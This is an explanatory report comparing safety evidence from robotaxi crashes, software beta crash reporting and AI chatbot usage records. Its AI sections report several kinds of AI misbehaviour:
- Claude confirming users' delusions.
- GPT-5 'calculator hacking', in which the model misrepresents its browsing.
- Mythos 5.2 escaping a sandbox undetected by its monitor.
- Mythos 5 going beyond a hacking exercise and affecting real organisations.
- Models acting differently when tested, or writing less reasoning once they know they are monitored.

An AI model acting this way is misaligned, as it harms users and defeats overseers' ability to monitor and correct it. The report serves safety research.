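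Driverless Waymo cars have a much better record. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reports a study of crashes between 2021 and 2024. Companies testing automated cars had to report even trivial damage during those years, whereas about half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the total. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Their crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was less data, it was 4% higher.

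Tesla's robotaxis had about 14 times as many recorded crashes per mile as Waymo's driverless cars, but Waymo's count includes only crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Tesla's 14 crashes were not filtered that way. If 22% of Tesla's crashes also met that standard, there would be about three, and the ratio would fall to three. Three crashes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles, a range that includes Waymo's rate of 1.3.

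The 22% may be too low for Tesla, because American regulators raised the reporting threshold in 2025, so companies no longer have to report many of the smallest bumps. Tesla's observers could also stop the car, so the software would presumably have crashed more often without them. Both points make Tesla's record look worse relative to Waymo's, but 800,000 miles is too few to estimate by how much.

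These data also cannot show how much trained operators affect the safety of Waymo's own cars. Another 25 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened with a person supervising, but the study has no separate mileage for supervised driving. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

Avride, another robotaxi developer, had 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor at the wheel, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Its cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects partly blocking the lane. One crash caused a minor injury. Avride said its rate of incidents per mile had fallen steadily. In August 2026, it recalled the software in 223 cars.

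Tesla has since expanded its service to five other cities and, in September 2026, started offering rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Electrek counted eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months, as Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already*. Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during faster trials with a test driver. Without mileage for each kind of driving, we can't tell which was more dangerous per mile, but the faster trials are an example of companies giving trained testers the riskier work.

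### Complaints, videos and official investigations

Members of the public can also report failures to a regulator, which in the US is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The regulator does not have to wait for the developer's engineers to decide that a problem matters. *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) lists three of NHTSA's investigations into Tesla's self-driving software. One concerns crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another concerns dozens of incidents in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, sometimes causing injuries. The third concerns Tesla's failure to report crashes promptly.

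Tesla's trained drivers in Europe recorded a similar weakness at traffic lights, where they took control from FSD 846 times. Their tests measured how often FSD needed help at particular lights while a trained driver was watching for mistakes. The American incidents show that customers do not always intervene in time, and that people get hurt as a result.

The public can prompt an official review with very little evidence. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three social media videos. Sixteen days later, the agency opened a review covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). The document's summary lists four reports of the problem, none from Tesla, and no crashes or injuries.

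Tesla's trained drivers in Europe had scored 652 encounters with school zones and marked only three as failures. European school zones have different rules, and the robotaxis may run different software, so both records could be accurate. But a video from a passenger or a passer-by can show behaviour that a company's testers accept or never encounter. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

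Complaints to NHTSA omit problems that drivers did not notice. The manufacturer's crash reports should be more complete, but NHTSA's third investigation casts doubt on that, and the public versions often lack the details needed to learn from them. Gioino found that Tesla, unlike its competitors, withheld the description of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the same problem with customers' cars in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Federal records listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but redactions limited what anyone outside Tesla and the agency could learn about the crashes.

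## Records from software betas: who takes part and what they report

Tesla kept the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lets anyone search the crash reports its users have sent in the past six months (Mujahid, Costa and Castelluccio, 2024, *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels*). Records from public betas like Firefox's show how closely the volunteers resemble other users and how many of the failures they encounter reach the developer.

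### How beta testers differ from other users

In *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users*, Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018) compared beta testers with standard users of ESET's security software for Windows. Anyone could download the beta, and testers got the product early and for free. The researchers recorded 87,896 beta installations in the second half of 2015 and 536,275 standard ones in early 2016. Removing duplicates and ESET's own staff left about 77,000 testers' computers and 499,000 standard users' computers. Each installation supplied details of the machine and its country, and about 5% of people also answered an optional questionnaire.

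With this many records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also measured the size of each difference. On their scale for comparing categories, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Country scored 0.26, and nothing else scored above 0.12.

| | Beta testers | Standard users |
|---|---|---|
| Lived in Iran | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Lived in the US | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Lived in Mexico | 7.4% | under 1.7% |
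| Used 32-bit Windows | 35.3% | 34.5% |
| Average age | 33.0 | 35.7 |
| Own computer skill, from 1 to 6 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| Sensitivity about privacy, from 1 to 6 | 4.76 | 4.81 |
| Belief that computers are safe from online attack, from 1 to 6 | 4.10 | 3.90 |

The testers had, if anything, slightly more computers with slow processors and little memory than standard users did, so they did not fit the image of enthusiasts with the latest machines. Only 52 standard users had a combination of processor speed, memory and Windows version that no tester had. But testers more often ran Windows 8 or 10, and standard users more often ran Windows 7. A compatibility problem with Windows 7 would therefore appear less often in the beta than after release.

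Testers were more likely than customers to be men and to be IT technicians. They were also more than twice as likely to open the screen for changing the installation folder, though only 2.6% did. Such testers may cope with a confusing warning that would stop a less confident customer, and so never report it. The two groups cared about privacy almost equally, so the beta doesn't seem to have put off people with private data to protect, although the most private people may have skipped the questionnaire.

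The difference in countries between testers and customers could hide translation faults or clashes with programs that are popular in one place. The study covered only the English version of the software, which may explain part of the difference. If ESET offered the beta in fewer languages than the finished product, the sample would include a Mexican tester using the English beta but exclude a Mexican customer using the Spanish version.

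Stavova and colleagues concluded that the testers represented standard users reasonably well and that ESET could keep accepting everyone. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to list faults. Iranians were badly underrepresented, but the 2,306 who took part gave a 99% chance that at least one would encounter a fault affecting one Iranian user in 500. A company with 1,000 testers would have had about 30 Iranians and only a 6% chance that any of them would encounter it. The researchers therefore advise companies with few testers to be more selective about whom they accept.

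Firefox's testers were much less typical. Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users* (2010) reports a survey of more than 30,000 people, about 7% of those using the beta. Of the respondents, 96% were men, more than three-quarters were under 35, and 71% rated their technical skill as advanced. Mozilla called the sample "far from representative" and planned to recruit more women, older people and less technical users. Keen young men may have been the most likely to answer the survey, which would exaggerate the imbalance.

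### Correcting for who takes part

A developer who knows how testers differ from users can correct a failure rate by weighting, the method used to turn a test crew's count in roadworks into a rate for ordinary driving. The following example uses ESET's real shares for Iran, a beta with 10,000 testers, and invented failure rates. In this example, the new version clashes with a program popular in Iran, so it fails for 5% of people there and 1% of people elsewhere. Each group's weight is its share of users divided by its share of testers.

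| | Testers | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 300 | 15 | 5.4 | 81 |
| Elsewhere | 9,700 | 97 | 0.86 | 84 |
| Total | 10,000 | 112 | | 165 |

The failure rate among testers is 1.12%, but the weighted rate, which is what users would experience after release, is 1.65%. Weighting makes the estimate less stable because the result depends heavily on a few Iranian testers. If 19 of them had failures instead of 15, the weighted rate would rise to 1.86%, while the unweighted rate would hardly change.

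An alternative is matching, in which the developer keeps all 300 Iranian testers and picks 1,552 of the others at random, so that Iranians make up 16.2% of the new sample. The expected failure rate is again 1.65%, but this method ignores more than 8,000 testers. To match on several characteristics at once, the developer looks for testers who share, for example, a user's country, operating system and graphics card.

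Mozilla has had to correct for differences between its beta and release users. According to its *Size WebRender experiment for release 66*, when Mozilla was planning a trial of WebRender, a new system for drawing web pages, about 5% of release users had suitable graphics hardware, compared with 2.5% of beta users. Each suitable beta user would therefore need a weight of two to match the release population. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, also lists a Mozilla project on matching beta and release users that was last updated in 2021.

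Even so, in 2024 Mujahid and colleagues, two of whom work at Mozilla, were still calling for a way to predict how a crash would affect people using the finished browser. They were mainly concerned with Nightly, an even earlier version of Firefox than Beta, whose users tend to have more powerful machines. Prediction is difficult partly because engineers keep fixing crashes as a version moves from one group of users to the next. Mozilla may also switch on an experimental feature for everyone using Nightly but for only some people using Beta or the finished browser. And it sends new versions to a few users first, so early crash counts are too low.

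Crash rates for a new version, by contrast, look too high at first. *Better or worse* (2017), a post about Firefox's crash data, gives two reasons. Firefox installs an update when it restarts, so people whose browsers crash a lot tend to get the new version sooner. They have also had little time to use it, so the developer divides their crashes by very few hours of use.

A beta needs many users before its figures become consistent. In early notes on Firefox 3.6, Mozilla found that daily crash measurements became more consistent once the first beta had 200,000 to 250,000 users. The schedule is now tighter. According to Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*, Firefox moves from beta to release every two weeks, and new beta builds ship three times a week. Mozilla therefore has only two or three days to collect data on each build before the next one appears.

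Weighting can't correct for a group with no testers, such as the 109 college-educated women in their seventies among ESET's standard users. It also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, including differences in how people use the product. ESET tells people not to run its betas on working systems that contain important data. A tester who follows this advice by using a spare laptop may have the same age, country and processor as a standard user, but will not use the software in the same way. But many testers may ignore the advice, since testers and standard users in the 2015 study rated the data on their computers as about equally private.

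### Which crashes reach the developer

When Firefox crashes, the user can choose whether to send a report. *Mission Control 1.0* (2018), a Mozilla engineer's announcement of a dashboard for tracking crashes, calls these reports an "arbitrary sample". The dashboard uses telemetry instead.

Sample size depends heavily on how the browser prompts users to send reports. On Nightly, a bar at the top of the window later reminded people about reports they had not sent. Over 28 days, 51,000 of the 60,000 Nightly reports came through this reminder, compared with 2,000 of 100,000 on Beta. Mozilla calculated that if Beta followed the Nightly pattern, its reports would rise from between 80 and 400 an hour to between 533 and 2,666. That would put Beta's existing capture rate at no more than about 15%.

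A change in people's willingness to report can also look like a change in the software. Mozilla has warned that a 5% rise in the response rate produces a 5% rise in reported crashes. The counting method can even change which version looks more stable. In Mozilla's *Investigate why Beta's crash rates are better than Release according to arewestableyet.com*, an engineer described a case in which Beta looked more stable than the finished browser when measured by submitted reports per 100 daily installations, but less stable when measured by telemetry.

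Developers also have to choose between counting crashes and counting people. FOSDEM's *The most fun you'll ever have dealing with Firefox crashes* (2025), a conference talk, explains the difference with an example of 100 users. If two of them have three crashes each, the crash rate is 6%, but the incidence (the share of people with any crash) is 2%. One broken computer can greatly inflate the crash rate while adding only one person to the incidence.

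Telemetry is less selective than written reports, but people may still have to agree to it. In 2011, fewer than 3% of the people Mozilla asked opted in. Mozilla could check whether these volunteers were typical because nearly every copy of Firefox already sent its start-up time by another route. *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) reports no reliable difference between the start-up times of volunteers and those of everyone else, though the same may not hold for crashes. But *Analysis Gotchas*, a Mozilla guide for data analysts, calls people who tick a box in the finished browser to share extra data "useless for analysis" because they are so self-selected. Pre-release versions share this extra data by default.

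Even when a failure reaches the developer, the developer can overlook it among the others. Mujahid and colleagues describe a network fault that froze Firefox. It was present in Nightly and Beta, but it affected so few of their users that Mozilla overlooked it until the finished version came out. In a hypothetical example, a fault that affects one user in 10,000 would freeze 20 browsers in a beta with 200,000 users, which the developer could easily blame on a few faulty computers, but it would freeze 10,000 browsers in a release with 100 million users.

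### How Microsoft sorts automatic reports

Microsoft had the opposite problem, with far more reports than its programmers could read. In 1999 it began using Windows Error Reporting, which Hunt, Glerum and colleagues (2009) describe in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. After a crash, the user usually only has to agree to send a report, and can agree once for all future crashes.

The user's computer labels the failure with the program, the component and the exact place in the code where it occurred. Most reports contain little more than this label, and Microsoft's server counts the reports for each label. If programmers need more, the server requests a small snapshot of the computer's memory. It then uses more than 500 rules to identify the code that most likely caused the crash and move the report to a more accurate group. Under one rule, for example, it ignores common functions for copying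 memory, because the fault almost always lies in the code that called them.

Sorting reports by fault produces two kinds of mistake. In a trial of Office 2010, it may have put as many as 37% of reports into extra groups, making one fault look like several. Among crashes in the core of Windows in 2008, as many as 14% of reports may have shared a group with a different fault. The second mistake tends to correct itself, because reports of one fault keep arriving after programmers fix the other.

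A few faults cause a large share of the reports. About 9,000 Microsoft employees took part in the Office trial, and the 20 most common faults in each program produced between 30% and 50% of its reports. Within three weeks, programmers had fixed the faults behind more than 22% of reports. *Locating Crashing Faults based on Crash Stack Traces* (2014) describes a similar pattern in Firefox, where 103 faults caused 49,441 crash reports, about 480 each. That study used only reports linked to faults that Mozilla had already fixed, so it leaves out rare crashes that nobody explained.

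Large numbers of reports also helped Microsoft find causes it couldn't have identified from any single report. In one group of crashes inside Windows, 96% of the computers had a particular company's device driver installed, far more than the driver's market share. The company checked the driver's code and found that it was corrupting memory. In another case, a processor manufacturer had already documented a fault but didn't know how often it occurred until Microsoft shared the data.

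During the Windows Vista beta, programmers fixed 5,000 faults that automatic reports had exposed and Microsoft's code-checking tools had missed. Across seven products, faults reported automatically were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as faults reported by people. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* attributes this difference to what the reports contain, since automatic reports record the program's internal state, while people describe only symptoms. But programmers saw automatic reports only after enough similar ones had come in, so those faults were presumably more common and more worth fixing anyway.

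In paid crowd testing, a company recruits many people online to look for faults. They submit written reports, so someone has to sort out the duplicates, as in the jEdit experiment. A company that pays for each new fault gives testers a reason to look for unusual ones, but it also has to decide who found each fault first and reject reports of things that aren't faults. Beta users with automatic reporting produce far more duplicates with almost no work, and the duplicates show how common each fault is.

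Written reports are still necessary because Windows Error Reporting handles only events that software can detect, such as crashes, freezes and failed installations. Someone has to notice other faults and tell the developer. For example, a spreadsheet can add up a column wrongly without crashing, and security software can keep running normally after failing to recognise a virus. The 2018 Windows update that deleted some users' documents did not crash either.

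### Estimating what testers have not met

Duplicates can also help a developer estimate the share of future failures that will come from faults nobody has seen yet. If testers' computers record n failures, and s faults appear exactly once among them, the estimate is s/n. For example, if 1,000 failures include 20 faults that appeared only once, about 2% of failures after release will come from faults new to the developer.

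To see why this works, suppose a fault causes a share p of all failures. The chance that it never appears among n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected undiscovered share. The chance that it appears exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of s/n, slightly more than it adds to the undiscovered share. On average, the estimate is therefore a little too high, which is safer than being too low.

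The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using it to decide when a beta is ready for release in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. Unlike many reliability methods, the estimate doesn't require the developer to know the operational profile, because testers who use the product as customers do will meet each fault in the same proportion as customers would.

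The estimate s/n is an upper bound only on average. In simulations of a program with 20 equally common faults, the estimate after 25 failures was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of runs, so a cautious developer would add a margin for chance. If n counts only failures, s/n does not measure how many users will have a failure.

The method fails with ordinary bug lists. Many users don't report a fault, or see that someone else already has, so most faults appear on the list only once, however many people they affect. If every fault appears once, s equals n, and the estimate is that 100% of future failures will be new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore recommend telemetry that records each encounter with a fault. They tested the method only on simulated data.

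### What carries over to products that can injure

Automatic reporting transfers well from software to cars but, as in security software, it misses failures the system does not detect. For example, a car that passes too close to a cyclist it has not detected records no failure unless the driver reacts.

Weighting can also be applied to driving data, as in the earlier comparison of Tesla's motorway and town miles. But injuries are much rarer than browser crashes, so the weighted figures are less stable. With a weight of 5.4, a single serious road crash in an underrepresented group would count as more than five.

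Microsoft's programmers start with the faults that produce the most reports. This makes sense when one software crash is about as bad for the user as another, but it does not suit car safety. A car maker that ranked faults this way might fix an awkward lane change reported by thousands of owners before a failure to detect pedestrians at night reported by three. Mozilla could repair the frozen browsers after release, but a car company has to investigate the pedestrian failure while it has only three reports. The s/n estimate does not account for severity either. It gives a cosmetic glitch the same weight as a crash on the sign-in screen, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a measure of severity.

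## Usage records from AI models

The record of a chatbot conversation contains what the user asked and what the model answered, so the developer can examine it later for bad advice even if the user noticed nothing wrong. Crash reports like Mozilla's would miss this kind of failure because a chatbot doesn't crash when it gives bad advice. AI companies now search millions of conversations for failures, and OpenAI also uses old conversations to test new models before release.

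### From conversations to failure rates

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, looked for three problems that might weaken users' own judgment: Claude encouraging false beliefs, users letting Claude decide what is right or wrong, and users handing personal decisions over to it. In some conversations, for example, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

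There were too many conversations for anyone to read, and many were private, so the team used Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues built this tool to find patterns without anyone reading the original text. A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model used written definitions to rate each problem in each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe", and summarised the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without personal details.

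OpenAI's software deletes account links and identifying details from ChatGPT conversations before the company analyses them, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A developer can then sample conversations at random to measure a failure rate, or select the ones most worth examining. OpenAI selects them with a method called LASER, which it describes on its *Alignment Research Blog*.

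People still have to check some of the classifications. In one study, Anthropic checked those for conversations that users had chosen to share, for instance by submitting feedback. These checks matter most when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure occurs in one conversation in 2,000. A million conversations then contain 500 failures, and a good classifier might find 450 of them. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, and the measured rate is nearly three times the true one. Reviewers who read a few hundred of the flagged conversations would find that only about 31% were real failures, and they could use that figure to correct most of the overestimate.

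When Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level of each other. But "moderate" and "severe" are neighbouring levels, so the estimated rate of severe cases could still be far from the true rate. The small model also discarded just over a tenth of the conversations that had a moderate or severe problem or risk factor.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which the classifier found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate problem of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

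These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people often don't return to tell a chatbot how things turned out.

### Why satisfied users are a poor alarm

Claude's users can rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of three problems, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe case had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. If every rating is either up or down, a developer who reviewed only thumbs-down conversations would find proportionally fewer of these problems than one who reviewed a random sample of rated conversations.

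Users' messages help explain the ratings. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, which Claude had confirmed. Most still believed them, though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Another group of about 50 users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. Users who regret sending a message might go back and complain, which those who still believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to do.

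Ratings remain useful for failures that users can see, such as code that won't run. They work badly when the model fails by convincing or flattering the user, as with a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants in Bean's experiment who decided to stay at home with a dangerous headache might also have rated the chatbot highly.

Using such ratings in training could make the problem worse. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it still sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to weaken the user's judgment.

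Users choose whether to leave ratings, and some may want a chatbot to decide for them, so the higher ratings don't prove that users were misled. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe problem rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This may be because Claude changed or because different people started leaving ratings. Similarly, Firefox crash reports may rise only because more people agreed to send them.

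### Users whom red teamers do not resemble

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a category that includes users in an acute crisis or immediate danger. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of these daily. A user's vulnerability makes a bad answer more harmful, though it is not itself a failure of the model. The three problems were also more common in conversations with more vulnerable users.

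A red teamer can pretend to be in crisis and check how the model replies, but she can't learn this way how many users are in crisis, or what they say that she would not have thought of. She may also end the conversation too soon. In most of the patterns of distorted belief, the problem grew over the conversation as the user looked for agreement, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. A tester who grades one answer at a time might see only a slightly too agreeable reply.

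Finding these problems requires a large sample of real conversations. Someone who read 500 conversations chosen at random would have a 32% chance of finding at least one with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

Some red teamers recognise the gap. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed more than a dozen people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They report that subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, and that red teaming paid too little attention to users. They attribute this largely to the organisations, which resisted change or carried on as before, and recommend bringing user research into red teaming. The participants were between 20 and 35 years old, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. People in this group may find it hard to imagine how a lonely pensioner would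 use a chatbot. The interviews suggest which risks testers miss, but can't be used to estimate how many.

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare red-teaming to the early years of social media, when companies relied on their own engineers to recognise harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. The essay bases its argument on history and includes no new data on red teams. It describes attempts to widen the pool of testers, including a 2023 event where more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make language models misbehave.

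### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Usage records describe a model that customers already have, but a developer preparing a release needs to know about the next one. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a way to use these records to learn about a model before its release, and they extended it in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the later version.

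The researchers first pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after each one, including the old model's answer. The new model then writes its own answer. An automated auditor searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another language model, the grader, counts the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

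The team tried this on four versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results from real use. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

| Type of content | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
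|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The researchers also compared replaying conversations with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual test did so in seven. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where it could not predict any change because it had recorded a rate of 0.0% for every model.

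The researchers got about as good a forecast overall, with much less work, by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Replaying conversations was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that replaying was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong for those that do.

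The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the software used for the replay and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than one might expect, at least between such similar models.

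Matching the real product is hardest when testing AI agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tried this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator could consult a copy of the code, earlier tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

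Replaying old conversations with a new model can also expose failures before any customer experiences them. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that replaying conversations from the previous model would have revealed it before release. The evidence is limited to this one case, because calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from that period.

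The checks after release can also miss the grader's errors, because the same grader scores both the forecast and the outcome. If it missed half of all hateful answers both times, the forecast would still look accurate. The replay produces only one new answer per conversation, following replies that the old model wrote. A new model that gradually led users into a delusion might therefore look harmless, although generating several answers in a row did not noticeably improve the forecasts in OpenAI's early experiments.

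OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown type of failure takes even more data, because the auditor may not notice a single example. The team looked for new misbehaviour in about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4, assuming that the auditor would reliably notice anything that appeared at least ten times. The auditor found nothing new, which on that assumption rules out new types more common than about one in 35,000 answers. If the auditor noticed every example, the same result would rule out anything more common than one in 233,000, by the rule of three.

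### What specialists look for

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. If the failure is a working recipe for a biological weapon, a developer can't wait for it to turn up. Few customers ask for such a recipe, most couldn't tell whether it would work, and someone who wanted to use it would be unlikely to report it. A biologist can ask the model for a recipe deliberately and judge whether it would work.

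Developers publish the results of this kind of testing in "system cards". The one for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers biological threats, hacking and malicious influence campaigns. It also includes a report by METR, an independent evaluation group, on the model's capabilities. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note, however, that most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services.

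Specialists can also measure the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards. Red teamers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but they still got round the safeguards of every system they tested. Ordinary conversations might show how often customers get round the rules, but not how long a determined expert would need.

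In another of AISI's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the least protected sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape. The result shows what the model can do when told to break out, but not how often it would break out when customers use it.

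Specialist tests can hurt outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model connected to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A tester who gives an agent internet access may not be able to contain the results, unlike one who asks a chatbot about poison.

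### When a model recognises a test

AISI researchers later repeated the hacking exercise in a simulation to learn why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

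This is one form of evaluation awareness, in which an AI model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Mythos 5 was apparently more reckless when it reasoned that nothing was real. Developers also worry about the opposite, a model that behaves well only in tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%, and running more of the same tests would make them more confident in that wrong figure.

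Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reported in December 2026. A model can consider this without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own tests came closer to measuring an effect, by looking for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity. In 43% of test transcripts, an AI judge linked such signs to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

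Without such an estimate, a good result is hard to interpret. When two earlier Claude models showed no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, AISI could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew about the test. Bad results are easier to use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat them as important evidence even if the model seems to think everything is simulated.

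Real conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own conversations and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched its reasoning for mentions of who might be overseeing or grading it.

| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
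| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 29% |

GPT-5.2 often recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. GPT-5.2 is an older model, and the conversations were ordinary chats, so the figures may not hold for newer models that work as agents.

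A model in real use may also know that it is being monitored. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew this, according to 凤凰网. Williams and colleagues' grader reads that reasoning to detect deception, so it would have less to read in both tests and customers' conversations. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let AISI monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

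### The privacy cost

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and trouble at work, and a conversation may identify someone even after software has removed the names. OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, "temporary chats" and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These limits protect privacy, but they make the sample less typical. Someone who wants to discuss an affair has good reason to choose a temporary chat, and the measured failure rates don't cover those chats.

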